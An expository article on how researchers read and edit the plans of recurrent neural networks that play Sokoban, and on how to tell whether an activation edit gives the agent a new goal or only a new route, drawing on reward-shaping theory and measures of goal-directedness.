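# Telling a changed goal from a changed plan in Sokoban-playing agents

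## Sokoban, the recurrent agent and its readable plan

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle game in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The rules are simple, but one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the damage shows, so AI researchers use the game to study planning. Small neural networks can learn to play it well by trial and error. Some of them hold a plan in a fairly literal sense. Researchers can read the numbers inside the network to find pushes that the agent will make dozens of moves later, and they can change what the agent does by overwriting those numbers.

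Every Sokoban level rewards the same result, so when an agent behaves differently after an edit, it is hard to tell whether it has a new goal or only a new plan for reaching the old one. Judging a case requires knowing the game, the network and how people read the agent's plan.

### The game

The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. If it moves towards an adjacent box, it pushes the box one square ahead, provided the square beyond is free. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. In the made-up two-box level below, `#` is wall, `$` a box, `.` a target and `@` the agent.

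```
########
#      #
# $  . #
#  @   #
# $  . #
#      #
########
```

The agent can solve the level in fourteen moves by walking round to the left of the upper box, pushing it three squares to the right, then coming back and doing the same with the lower box. It can also make the level unsolvable in two moves, by stepping left and then up, which pushes the upper box against the top wall. The agent would have to stand inside the wall to push the box back down, and the top row has no target. A position from which no sequence of moves solves the level is called a deadlock. The simplest example is a box stuck in a corner that isn't a target.

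The rules allow any box to go on any target. The agent could also push the upper box to the lower target and the lower box to the upper one, which would solve the level in ten pushes instead of six. An assignment pairs each box with the target it is to stand on. Four boxes and four targets allow 24 assignments, though the walls of a particular level often rule some out.

### Levels and reward

The agents described here learned on Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated levels. Each level has a playable area of 8×8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The levels come in three grades: unfiltered, medium and hard. Guez, Mirza and colleagues made the medium grade by keeping only levels that a trained network had failed ten times, and made the hard grade in the same way with a stronger network (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019).

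*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that receives +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Pushing a box off a target cancels the reward for putting it there, so any complete solution earns 14 points minus 0.1 per move. A solution of 30 moves, the median length for the unfiltered training levels, earns 11. The terminal objective, the result rewarded most in every level, is therefore to have all boxes on targets. Which box goes on which target, and in what order, affects the total only through the number of moves.

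Training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a point earned thirty moves from now counts for about 0.4. This gives some advantage to placing boxes early, even when two solutions are the same length.

The papers also differ on the penalty for each step. Guez and colleagues give it as 0.01, as do Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. With a penalty of 0.1, an agent loses a full point on a ten-move detour, as much as it earns for putting a box on a target, but with 0.01 it loses only a tenth of a point. Anyone who argues that an edited agent gave up reward for something else needs to know which penalty applies to that agent.

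### The network

The architecture is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced at DeepMind. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator of the game. Their evidence that it plans was behavioural. Giving it up to ten extra rounds of computation (now usually called thinking steps) before its first move raised its success on medium levels by about 5%.

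The most important version is DRC(3,3), which has three ConvLSTM layers that run three times per move. On each move, an encoder made of convolutional layers turns the picture of the board into a stack of grids. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every square, so the output keeps the shape of the board. The encoded board then goes through the ConvLSTM layers one after another. Each ConvLSTM layer has a memory of 32 grids, called channels, so it stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

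One pass through the three layers is called a tick. After each tick, the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer, so three ticks give nine layers of computation in sequence. After the third tick, the action head outputs a probability for each possible move, and the value head outputs an estimate of the reward still to come. The memory carries over to the next move, so the agent doesn't have to plan from scratch each time.

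The memory has two parts, a cell state *c* and a hidden state *h*. In each layer, at each square and in each channel, a tick updates them by

*c* = *f* · *c*(old) + *i* · *j*  and  *h* = *o* · tanh(*c*).

Here *i* is the new content, *j* sets how much of it enters, *f* sets how much of the old cell state remains, and *o* scales the output passed to the rest of the network. The network computes all four from the encoded board, the layer below and the previous *h*. The layers' filters cover 3×3 squares, so information moves one square per application. A shortcut that feeds in averages and maxima over the whole board carries some information faster.

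Two groups have opened up trained DRC(3,3) networks, and their agents differ in ways that are easy to overlook.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Board as the network receives it | 8×8 squares, each marked as one of seven symbols | 10×10 RGB pixels, with an outer ring of wall |
| Available actions | four directions, or standing still | four directions |
| Step cost | 0.01 | 0.1 |
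| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

Both agents learned on the 900,000 unfiltered training levels. The gap between them looks small on those levels, but the benefit of long training is clearer on harder ones. The agent of Taufeeque and colleagues solved 47.9% of medium validation levels after 100 million steps, 66.6% after 500 million and 76.6% at the end of training. Even without any edits, the finished agent fails almost one medium level in four, so a failure after an edit means little until it is compared with the unedited run.

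### Reading the plan with probes

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes for two facts about each square of the board. The box direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. The agent direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. (Taufeeque and colleagues instead use the direction in which the agent leaves it.) Either label can also be "never".

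These labels describe what the agent goes on to do, so they can be assigned only after the episode ends. Bush and colleagues therefore ran their agent for 3,000 episodes, labelled the squares afterwards, and fitted probes to *g*, the list of 32 cell-state activations that one layer holds at one square. For each of the five classes *k*, the probe computes a score *w*ₖ · *g*, where *w*ₖ is a learned list of weights, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Such a probe has 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban by itself. Probes with the raw board as their input did much worse, so most of the answer must come from the network's own computation. Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped only a little, which suggests that the network stores information about a square at that square.

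When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly join into paths from boxes to targets. These future moves and pushes, readable before they happen, are the plan. On hard levels, leaving out the first five steps, the probes of Taufeeque and colleagues reached an F1 score of 86.4 for box directions and 72.3 for agent directions. (F1 falls with missed and false predictions and is 100 when there are none.) The box probe was still right at least 90% of the time for pushes 50 steps away. These probes took more input, 192 numbers per square from both parts of the memory in all three layers.

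The plan's arrows show where each box is to go but largely leave open which box goes first. Bush and colleagues also tried to predict the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead, using probes that took in a whole layer's cell state. These probes had 64 times as many weights but beat the raw-board baseline by only a small margin.

A probe can decode information that the network never uses. Testing whether the network uses it requires editing that information, and editing the box directions changes what the agent does.

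### Reading the plan from path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a probe is often unnecessary. They inspected all 96 channels of the 2-billion-step network's hidden state by hand. In many of these, the path channels, high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move from that square in a particular direction. There are 20 path channels for box movement, 10 for agent movement and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight respond mainly to targets, with some activity on boxes or the agent, eight hold the next action, and 21 have no clear label.

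To check the sorting, the researchers wiped what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Wiping the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The plan therefore seems to be mostly in the channels labeled as path channels, though the labels are approximate. A regression on the board's contents and the agent's later moves reproduced the box-movement channels with a correlation of 66.4%, and the agent-movement channels with only 50.8%. Many channels are also offset from the board by a square or two, so a reader has to correct for the shift before trusting an arrow.

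Path channels also carry a little timing information, which the arrows lack. Short-term channels are active for moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels for moves ten to fifty steps ahead. When the plan has two boxes crossing the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push, and the matching short-term channel becomes active only after the earlier push is over.

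The detailed account covers a single trained network. An automatic labelling method found similar channels in four others with different random starting points. The average across all five networks was about 27 channels for boxes and 7 for the agent.

### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues built levels to watch the arrows appear tick by tick. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they met. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way, then shifted to a longer path. In others, two boxes had paths to the same target for a few ticks, until one of the paths moved to another target. A plan can therefore change which box goes to which target without any edit. Plans formed even in levels that contained no agent, although some of these later faded, and nobody has explained why. These are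 selected examples, and pictures of the arrows cannot show what makes them grow.

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues used the network's weights to trace how it forms a plan. The encoder's filters first raise activity in the path channels on squares beside boxes, targets and the agent. Filters between the path channels, which they call plan extension kernels, then lengthen these short segments. In the channel for "box moves right", for example, a forward kernel extends activity from an active square to the next square on the right, and a backward kernel, working from the target, extends it to the next square on the left. Other kernels add turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to run straight until negative contributions at walls, at targets or beside boxes stop it.

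The kernels that extend a path segment can also carry negative activity back along it, erasing the squares that led to an obstacle. In a 20×20 test level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative activity then spread back towards the junction and weakened the path there. The alternative branch grew in its place and met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the plan continued through the wall. They repeated this kind of intervention on positions from 512 levels, and it prevented pruning of the path in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative activity having other functions in the short-term channels.

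Part of that work is choosing between competing paths. Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appear at first, with nearly equal activity on the box's square. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the slightly stronger one suppresses the other, and within a step or two only one path is left. Setting the connections between the two channels to zero left both paths in place. Long-term channels are not involved in this competition, and plans for later pushes remain intact.

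In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues saw no evidence of two plans present at once, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search among alternatives. These findings show that rival paths do coexist for a while. Whether their competition counts as search depends partly on the definition, since the 2024 paper required the plan with the highest predicted value to win. Here the path with the strongest activation wins, and activation strength does not track path length. Shorter paths still usually win because they connect sooner.

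The network then turns the winning box path into moves. Agent-movement channels copy the path, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push, and add the agent's walk to the box. Four other channels pick out the move for the agent's current square, and another four spread that move over the whole board for the action head to use.

All of this takes several ticks, and often several moves, so the first readable plan in an episode may be a poor one. When Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked at levels that their agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. With the extra time, it placed the first three boxes later and the last one sooner. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start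 of a level without touching a box, and that six thinking steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. A few pointless-looking moves at the start of a level are therefore normal and need not come from an edit.

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet say how or when the network makes the switch. They also report that slightly changing an obstacle, or moving the agent one square, sometimes produces a different plan with no visible advantage. So a fair comparison between an edited and an unedited run has to start from exactly the same board.

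## What would count as a new end when every level rewards the same result

Suppose an edited agent and an unedited agent start from the same board, and only the edited one pushes the upper box to the lower target. Both solve the level, so we can't tell from the result whether the edited agent has a new goal or only a new plan.

An end is an outcome that the agent's behaviour is organised to bring about by whatever route is open. This suggests two tests for whether an edit has given the agent a new end. The edited agent must still reach the outcome when its usual route is blocked and another is open, and it must give up some reward for the outcome in a case where the unedited agent would not. If it fails either test, the evidence supports only a changed plan.

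To count as having a new goal, an agent must reliably reach a particular outcome and give up reward to do so. Levels often have several equally good solutions, so an agent may reliably reach one outcome without losing reward just because it has to follow one of them. An edit can also reduce reward without changing the goal, by forcing the agent along a path that happens to be long. Applying this criterion requires knowing what the agent is already rewarded for.

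### What the reward leaves open

If no box starts on a target, a four-box level solved in *n* steps returns

14 − 0.1*n*

before discounting. (Each box that starts on a target lowers the total by one, and with the smaller step cost the formula is 14 − 0.01*n*.) Solutions of equal length therefore tie. In the two-box level drawn earlier, where the total is 12 − 0.1*n*, the agent can start with either box. Both orders take 14 moves and return 10.6.

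An agent loses far more reward by failing than by taking a long route. Taufeeque and colleagues stop evaluation episodes after 120 steps. An agent that runs out of time has lost 12 points to step penalties and gained at most 3 from placed boxes, so its return is between −12 and −9. A solution on the last step still returns 2, which is 11 points more than the best failure.

The formula fits the published averages. The finished agent solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels with an average return of 10.52, which implies solutions of about 33 moves. But average return is a poor guide to an edit's effect. A one-point fall could mean that every solution takes ten more moves, or that one level in twenty has gone from a 30-move solution to a failure with three boxes placed. An evaluation therefore has to report success rate and solution length separately.

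### Placed boxes as a potential

The +1 and −1 for moving boxes on and off targets look like rewards for something other than finishing. The theory of reward shaping explains when such extra rewards matter, and its central result comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Designers often add small rewards to guide learning, but careless ones change what is best for the agent to do. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. A Sokoban agent that got +1 for pushing a box onto a target, with no −1 for pushing it off, could likewise collect points by moving the same box on and off repeatedly.

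The safe kind of extra reward uses a potential, a number Φ(*s*) attached to each state *s* of the game. For a step from *s* to *s′*, the agent receives

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. Adding *F* to any reward function leaves the set of best policies unchanged (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the converse, no other bonus on single transitions carries this guarantee for every task, apart from rescaling the reward. Klassen adds that the value of every policy in a given state shifts by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. That matters for an agent as fallible as the DRC.

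Now let Φ be the number of boxes on targets. Without discounting, *F* is +1 when a box goes onto a target, −1 when one comes off and 0 otherwise, which is exactly the Sokoban reward. The +1 then only guides the agent toward finishing the level, so an edited agent that leaves its first box until late hasn't abandoned any separate goal that the reward defines.

The match is not perfect, however. At the training discount of 0.97, proper shaping would charge the agent 0.03 per step for every box already on a target. The Sokoban reward makes no such charge:

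Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) = [0.97Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)] + 0.03Φ(*s′*).

The left-hand side is the reward the agent receives, and the bracket is proper shaping. The remainder is a reward of 0.03 per step for each box on a target, which explains why placing boxes early is an advantage.

The extra return from placing a box early is small but large enough to mislead an observer. Placing the first box at step 10 instead of step 20 adds about 0.20 to the discounted return. Making a 30-move solution one move longer, with the last box arriving one move later, subtracts about 0.18. So an agent that takes 31 moves in order to place its first box ten moves sooner still earns a slightly higher return under its training reward. Someone who only counted steps would see an extra move and might attribute it to a new end. Two solutions tie only if their discounted returns are equal as well as their lengths. The two orders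 in the two-box level do tie, since each places a box at move 6 and another at move 14.

Episodes that end unsolved cause another mismatch. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over an episode of *N* steps. Everything in the middle cancels, and the shaped return is

*U*(shaped) = *U* + γᴺΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀),

where *s*ₙ is the state in which the episode stops. The starting potential is the same for every policy, but the final one depends on what the agent did. In his example, an agent can finish in a state worth 100 points with a potential of 10, or in a state worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. With almost any discount factor it will now prefer the worthless state. The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

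Sokoban's reward does not distinguish between solutions of the same length, because every solution ends with all boxes on targets. In a failed episode, though, the agent keeps up to 3 points for the boxes it has placed. Taufeeque and colleagues cut training episodes off at a random limit between 91 and 120 steps, so the agent encountered such endings during training. After a deadlock, it can still earn points by placing other boxes. If an edit causes a deadlock and the agent then carefully puts three boxes on targets, the ordinary reward is enough to explain that behavior.

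### The history and the final board

The network's input marks which squares hold boxes but doesn't identify each box, and the reward doesn't distinguish between boxes either. All 24 ways of assigning the four boxes to the four targets therefore end with boxes on the same four squares, whatever order the agent places them in.

The final board does not show which box went to which target, or in what order, so a researcher has to follow each box push by push from the start. A reward that depended only on the final arrangement of boxes could not favour one assignment over another, because it would have no record of the earlier moves.

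A box left on an unrewarded square is different because it is visible on the final board. With four boxes and four targets, a box resting anywhere else leaves a target empty and the level unsolved. If the box only passes over the square on its way to a target, the agent can still solve the level, and the visit is again visible only in the history. So anyone who claims that an edited agent is "after" a certain square has to specify whether the box is meant to visit the square or stay there.

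Shaping theory also covers facts about the history. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the potential depend on the list of states visited so far and argues that the best policies still don't change. By Grześ's sum, this holds in an episode of limited length only if the potential is back at zero when the episode ends.

This distinguishes guidance from an end fairly exactly. Suppose the agent earns an extra point when the upper box reaches the lower target. If it loses that point at the end of the episode, with the discount properly accounted for, the bonus is guidance and the best policies don't change. If it keeps the point, then, ignoring discounting, it will accept a solution up to ten moves longer to get it. In the two-box level, solving with the boxes swapped takes 22 moves, eight more than the direct solution, so the agent should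 swap them if it keeps the bonus but not if it has to give it back.

An edit doesn't add a reward, but the behaviour it produces may resemble either a changed goal or a changed plan. The two look the same until the agent has to give something up to keep its preferred assignment.

### Three grades of change

The weakest change an edit can make to an agent's preferences is to a tie-breaker, so that the agent picks a different solution among those with equal returns. With a stronger preference, the agent accepts a longer solution to reach some outcome, but still solves the level. If the outcome is an overriding end, the agent pursues it even when that leaves the level unsolved.

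| Grade | Example in the two-box level | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | It always starts with the lower box | Nothing, since both orders take 14 moves |
| Paid preference | It swaps the boxes, taking 22 moves instead of 14 | 0.8 points, or 0.08 with the smaller step cost |
| Overriding end | It leaves a box on a square that isn't a target | At least 11 points before discounting |

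A tie-breaker, however regular, does not meet the criterion for a new end, because the agent gives up nothing and a changed plan explains everything it does. Taufeeque and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that an edit can hold the agent to one of two equally valued plans. Without further tests, this result is evidence of a tie-breaker at most.

If an agent takes extra moves to reach an outcome it prefers, a researcher could in principle measure the strength of that preference. The researcher would build a series of levels in which the preferred outcome takes two extra moves, then four, then six, and look for the point where the agent goes back to the shorter solution. Multiplying the extra moves at that point by the agent's own step penalty would express the preference in units of reward.

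Discounting also changes how much reward an agent gives up for an overriding end. Suppose the agent could have finished in 30 moves but instead leaves the last box off its target until time runs out. It loses 20 points in the plain sum but only about 5.8 after discounting, because the finishing bonus was many moves away and most of the step penalties come late. Giving up the level still loses a lot of reward, but the gap between that loss and the loss from a long detour is smaller than the undiscounted figures suggest.

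It is hard to tell whether an edited agent takes extra moves and fails levels in pursuit of an outcome or because the edit damaged its plan. An agent pursuing an outcome should take extra moves when the outcome requires them, but not when it requires none or is out of reach. There is no reason to expect damage to produce this pattern. An agent that takes ten extra moves in every level, whether or not they bring the outcome any closer, has probably just become worse at Sokoban.

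The grade a researcher finds also depends on the levels used. On a level where the preferred assignment is among the shortest solutions, an agent with an overriding end for that assignment behaves exactly like one with a new tie-breaker, so the test can establish only a minimum grade. To test for a higher grade, a researcher needs a conflict level, where the candidate end and the terminal objective require different behaviour.

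### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising. Ng and Russell worked on this problem in 2000. The central difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how many, assuming unlimited data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

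Suppose one knows every optimal action in every state. A second reward function *R*₂ fits just as well whenever there is some function Ψ on states for which

E[*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΨ(*s′*)] ≤ Ψ(*s*),

with equality exactly when *a* is one of the optimal actions. Here Ψ works as a new set of values for the states. The optimal actions must live up to those values, and every other action must fall short by some amount, but the amount is free. Perfect behaviour therefore shows which action is best and leaves open how much worse the next one is.

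Watching an agent solve ordinary Sokoban levels cannot show how strongly it prefers a particular assignment of boxes to targets. An agent that would take two extra moves for an assignment and one that would take forty act the same wherever the assignment requires no extra moves. Levels that require progressively more extra moves for the assignment can distinguish them, because the first agent will give it up while the second still keeps it.

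The uncertainty grows when we have only recorded episodes, because these cover only the states the agent visited. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in other states could then be almost anything, as long as they don't give the agent a reason to leave its usual path. A reward function could give 5 points for having a box in a certain corner, provided it penalized the push that leads there enough. A perfect agent would never make that push, so the recordings would contain no evidence of the 5 points.

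Editing an agent's network often leads it onto boards it would never have reached by itself. If it then does something odd, the edit may have created the tendency or exposed one that was already there. Researchers can check by having the unedited agent play from the same board.

An agent's mistakes can also give information about its reward. Skalse and colleagues also consider an agent that usually takes the best action but sometimes takes others, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the loss grows. These probabilities show how much the agent stands to lose by each action, which in a deterministic game like Sokoban determines the reward for every possible move up to potential shaping. One could then try to measure a preference from the probabilities in the DRC's action head, without waiting for the agent to choose differently. But the DRC would have to follow the same formula, and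 its training doesn't guarantee that.

Using many different levels is a safer way to narrow down the possible explanations. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity. Some ambiguity will remain, so anyone making a claim about an edited agent's end should name the rival explanations that the levels were built to exclude.

### Four views of what an end is

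The practical difficulty reflects a disagreement about what it means for an agent to have an end. On the simplest view, an agent's end is whatever it was rewarded for in training. This agent was rewarded for getting all boxes onto targets, so that is its end, and an edit can only make it better or worse at achieving that.

The reward explains how the network came to have its weights, and it gives the values needed to judge a sacrifice. But the reward is not among the network's inputs, and it has no further role once training is over. An edited copy and an unedited copy have the same training history. If the reward defines the agent's end, then even if the edited copy pushed a box into a corner in every level after the edit, its end would still be to get all boxes onto targets. Because this view gives the same answer whatever the agent does, it can't help us judge an edit. By definition, it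 also rules out goal misgeneralisation, where a network learns a goal that agreed with the reward during training but differs from it elsewhere.

It is more useful to treat the end as whatever stays constant while the routes change. The unedited agent pushes different boxes to different targets in different orders as the walls and starting positions vary, but on ordinary levels it nearly always finishes with every box on a target. That is the best reason to say that its end is solving the level. Likewise, if an edited agent's usual corridor is blocked and it finds another way to bring the same box to the same target, then pairing that box with that target is a better candidate for its end than following the original path.

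The two-part criterion rests mainly on this view, which has weaknesses. A result is constant only relative to some set of changes. If the walls allow only one assignment, it will stay constant for reasons unrelated to the agent. If a researcher repeats the edit at every move and adjusts it to each new layout, the researcher is producing the constancy. So the obstacles should affect things the edit doesn't touch, and other outcomes must remain possible. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the DRC sometimes fails to find a route that exists, and an agent can have an end without the skill to reach it in a changed level.

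Others would define an end as an internal representation with a certain causal role. Taufeeque and colleagues give a definition of this kind for plans. A plan is causally represented if a simple model can read the network's future actions from its present activations, and if changing the activations changes the actions as the model predicts. A definition of an end would have to require more. A simple model should be able to read the *outcome*, and changing the representation should lead the network to make new plans for the new outcome, from different starting positions and without further help.

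By this standard, the box directions are part of the plan, because they have to differ in every level. The few channels that respond mainly to targets look more promising as a representation of the goal, because they help stop a path when it reaches a target. There is less evidence that the agent represents "this target next". The 2024 probe for the next target reached an F1 score of only 54.3, and edits made with it changed the agent's action as intended in 4.6% of cases. The probe may have missed such a representation.

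Even a clean result from the target channels would be hard to interpret. If a false signal on an empty square made the agent bring boxes there, its end could have changed from targets to that square, or it could still be pursuing targets but be mistaken about where they are. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour on a single board. A representation's causal role includes what it does across many situations, so the internal view still needs tests of behaviour. But it can explain why an outcome stays constant, and it suggests where to make an edit.

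The last view, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that it is right to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to find. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They start with a candidate utility function, which assigns scores to outcomes. For each average score that an agent could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then measure how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actual choices than random guessing does.

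MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. The measure allows for degrees of skill, so it suits an agent that fails some levels. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an earlier approach by Kenton and colleagues (2023), which also uses causal graphs, only sorts systems into agents and non-agents.

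Applying the measure to Sokoban shows both the appeal of this view and its flaw. In the two-box level, an agent following a 14-move solution starts with two steps left, then can go up to fetch the upper box or down to fetch the lower one. The objective "all boxes on targets" gives each of these moves a probability of one half, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to its score. The objective "all boxes on targets, lower box first" predicts the downward move with certainty, which adds log 4, or 1.39, if the agent does go down. The richer description then scores higher even though the agent has given up nothing. Defining an end as part of the most predictive description would therefore make every regular tie-breaker an end.

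A supporter of the view could accept this and say that "end" was never a very deep notion, but the word would then no longer mark the difference that matters when someone edits a network, which is whether the agent will give something up. The measure can still detect that difference if the levels include cases where starting with the lower box takes extra moves. In those cases, an agent that prefers the lower box only as a tie-breaker should choose the shorter solution, and an agent that will accept extra moves to start with that box should choose the longer one. MacDermott and colleagues tried their method only in small-scale experiments, so using it on edited Sokoban agents is a proposal.

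The measure gives the same score to a policy that reliably does as badly as possible as to one that does as well as possible, so an agent that always avoids solving the level could get a high score for "all boxes on targets". MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to policies that do worse than chance.

The choice of candidate utility functions matters even more, because a utility function that rewards exactly the moves an agent makes will perfectly predict any deterministic agent, including one that an edit has broken. Each candidate therefore has to reward an outcome that the agent could reach in more than one way, and the researcher has to name the candidates before seeing what the edited agent does.

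## Making an edit, and what published edits have changed

To edit a DRC agent's plan, a researcher overwrites some of the numbers that the network stores for a square of the board. For example, to change a planned push from right to down, the researcher replaces numbers at the box's square with ones that represent "down". The network then keeps running, and the researcher watches where the box goes. Published studies have used three methods to choose the new numbers.

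### Writing a direction into a square

The simplest method reuses the probe that reads the plan. The probe of Bush and colleagues has a learned list of weights *w*ₖ for each of its five classes. They add the list for the class they want to the cell state *g* at a square:

*g′* = *g* + *w*ₖ.

The probe's score for that class was *w*ₖ · *g*, and it becomes

*w*ₖ · (*g* + *w*ₖ) = *w*ₖ · *g* + ‖*w*ₖ‖².

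The score rises by the squared length of *w*ₖ, whatever its starting value. If that increase is 25, a score of 10 becomes 35, which may be higher than the edit requires, while a score of −10 becomes 15, which may still be too low to exceed the other classes' scores. The score for each other class *j* usually changes too, by *w*ⱼ · *w*ₖ.

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues fixed the score they wanted and looked for the smallest change that would reach it. Let *z* be the stored numbers, *p* the probe's weights for the desired class and α the desired score. The score rises fastest in the direction of *p*, so the shortest way to α is a step in that direction:

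*z′* = *z* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *z* · *p*).

Multiplying both sides by *p* shows that the edit raises the score to exactly α if it was lower, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With α = 30, the edit adds 20 to a score of 10 and 40 to a score of −10. The researchers also set the scores of the other four classes to zero. They chose α by trial, settling on 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions. Lower values may fail to change the agent's behaviour, and high ones can make it move at random.

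Path channels make the probe unnecessary. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, another version of their path-channel study, change an activation *x* directly:

*x′* = *ax* + *b*.

With *a* = 0, this sets the activation to *b*. To turn a planned push to the right into a push down, for example, an editor would strengthen the box-down channels at the box's square and weaken the box-right channels there. The editor has to correct for each channel's offset from the board and know its sign, because one of the main box-down channels becomes strongly negative where a box is to go down. The size of *b* matters too. Since *h* = *o* · tanh(*c*), and both factors lie between −1 and 1 in this network, the network could never produce a hidden-state value of 5 by itself.

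A researcher must also choose which part of the memory to edit. In the network of Taufeeque and colleagues, replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step lowered performance by 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The network therefore carries most of its information between moves through the hidden state, which makes that the more obvious place to edit. Bush and colleagues nevertheless got strong results by editing the cell state of their agent.

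### Detours in handcrafted levels

Bush and colleagues tested their edits on two sets of levels they built by hand. Every level has a short route and a long one. In the agent-detour levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In the box-detour levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by either route. The unedited agent takes the short route. Each set has 200 levels, made from 25 base levels in eight orientations.

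On each square of the short route, the researchers add the vector for "never", meaning that the agent will not step onto that square again, or will not push a box off it again. They also add the vector for a direction that leads onto the long route. They place it on the route's first square when redirecting the agent, or on the box's starting square when redirecting a box. They add the "never" vector at every step, but stop adding the direction vector once the agent has followed it.

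The control was the same edits made with random vectors of about the same length. Each edit changed one layer, and the results were averaged over five trained or five random probes.

| Share of levels solved by the long route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent detour, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent detour, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box detour, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
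| Box detour, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well on agent detours. In layer 3 their success rate averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Random vectors along the short route are apparently sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The trained probes still did far better, but the box detours in layer 3 are the clearer result, because random vectors hardly ever produced them.

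Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the added vector and the number of squares they edited. In another set of handcrafted levels, which the agent fails by default, they used edits to steer it towards the optimal solution. They report that both experiments further support the claim that these representations influence behaviour as expected. The second experiment usefully complements the detours because its edits serve the terminal objective rather than work against a quick solution.

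None of this tests whether an edit gave the agent a new goal. An edit counts as successful only if the agent takes the long route *and* solves the level. An edited agent that abandoned the level to pursue something else would have counted as a failure, just like one that ignored the edit. The 98.8% success rate therefore cannot include any case where a new goal overrode solving the level.

The researchers mark the short route as unused at every step. This affects the agent's planning much as a wall would, though the level has no wall there, and the agent finishes the level another way. It loses a little reward because the detour takes extra moves, but the outcome is the same. If anything, the detours are evidence that the goal of "all boxes on targets" stays constant while the route changes.

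### Single moves in ordinary levels

Handcrafted levels help because the researcher knows both plans beforehand. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether edits also work at arbitrary moments in hard Boxoban levels, where there may be no good alternative plan. At each position, they tried to change the direction of the next move, then checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly.

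Edits to the box directions worked in 49.3% of 24,000 cases, compared with 7.1% for edits to the agent directions. Edits through probes for the next box or next target worked even less often. The researchers noticed that box edits seemed to fail when they would cause an obvious deadlock. For instance, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to leave that wall to reach its target.

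They therefore added a best-case score, which counts a position as a success if any of the three alternative directions works without causing an obvious deadlock. This raised the success rate to 82.5% for box directions and 20.7% for agent directions.

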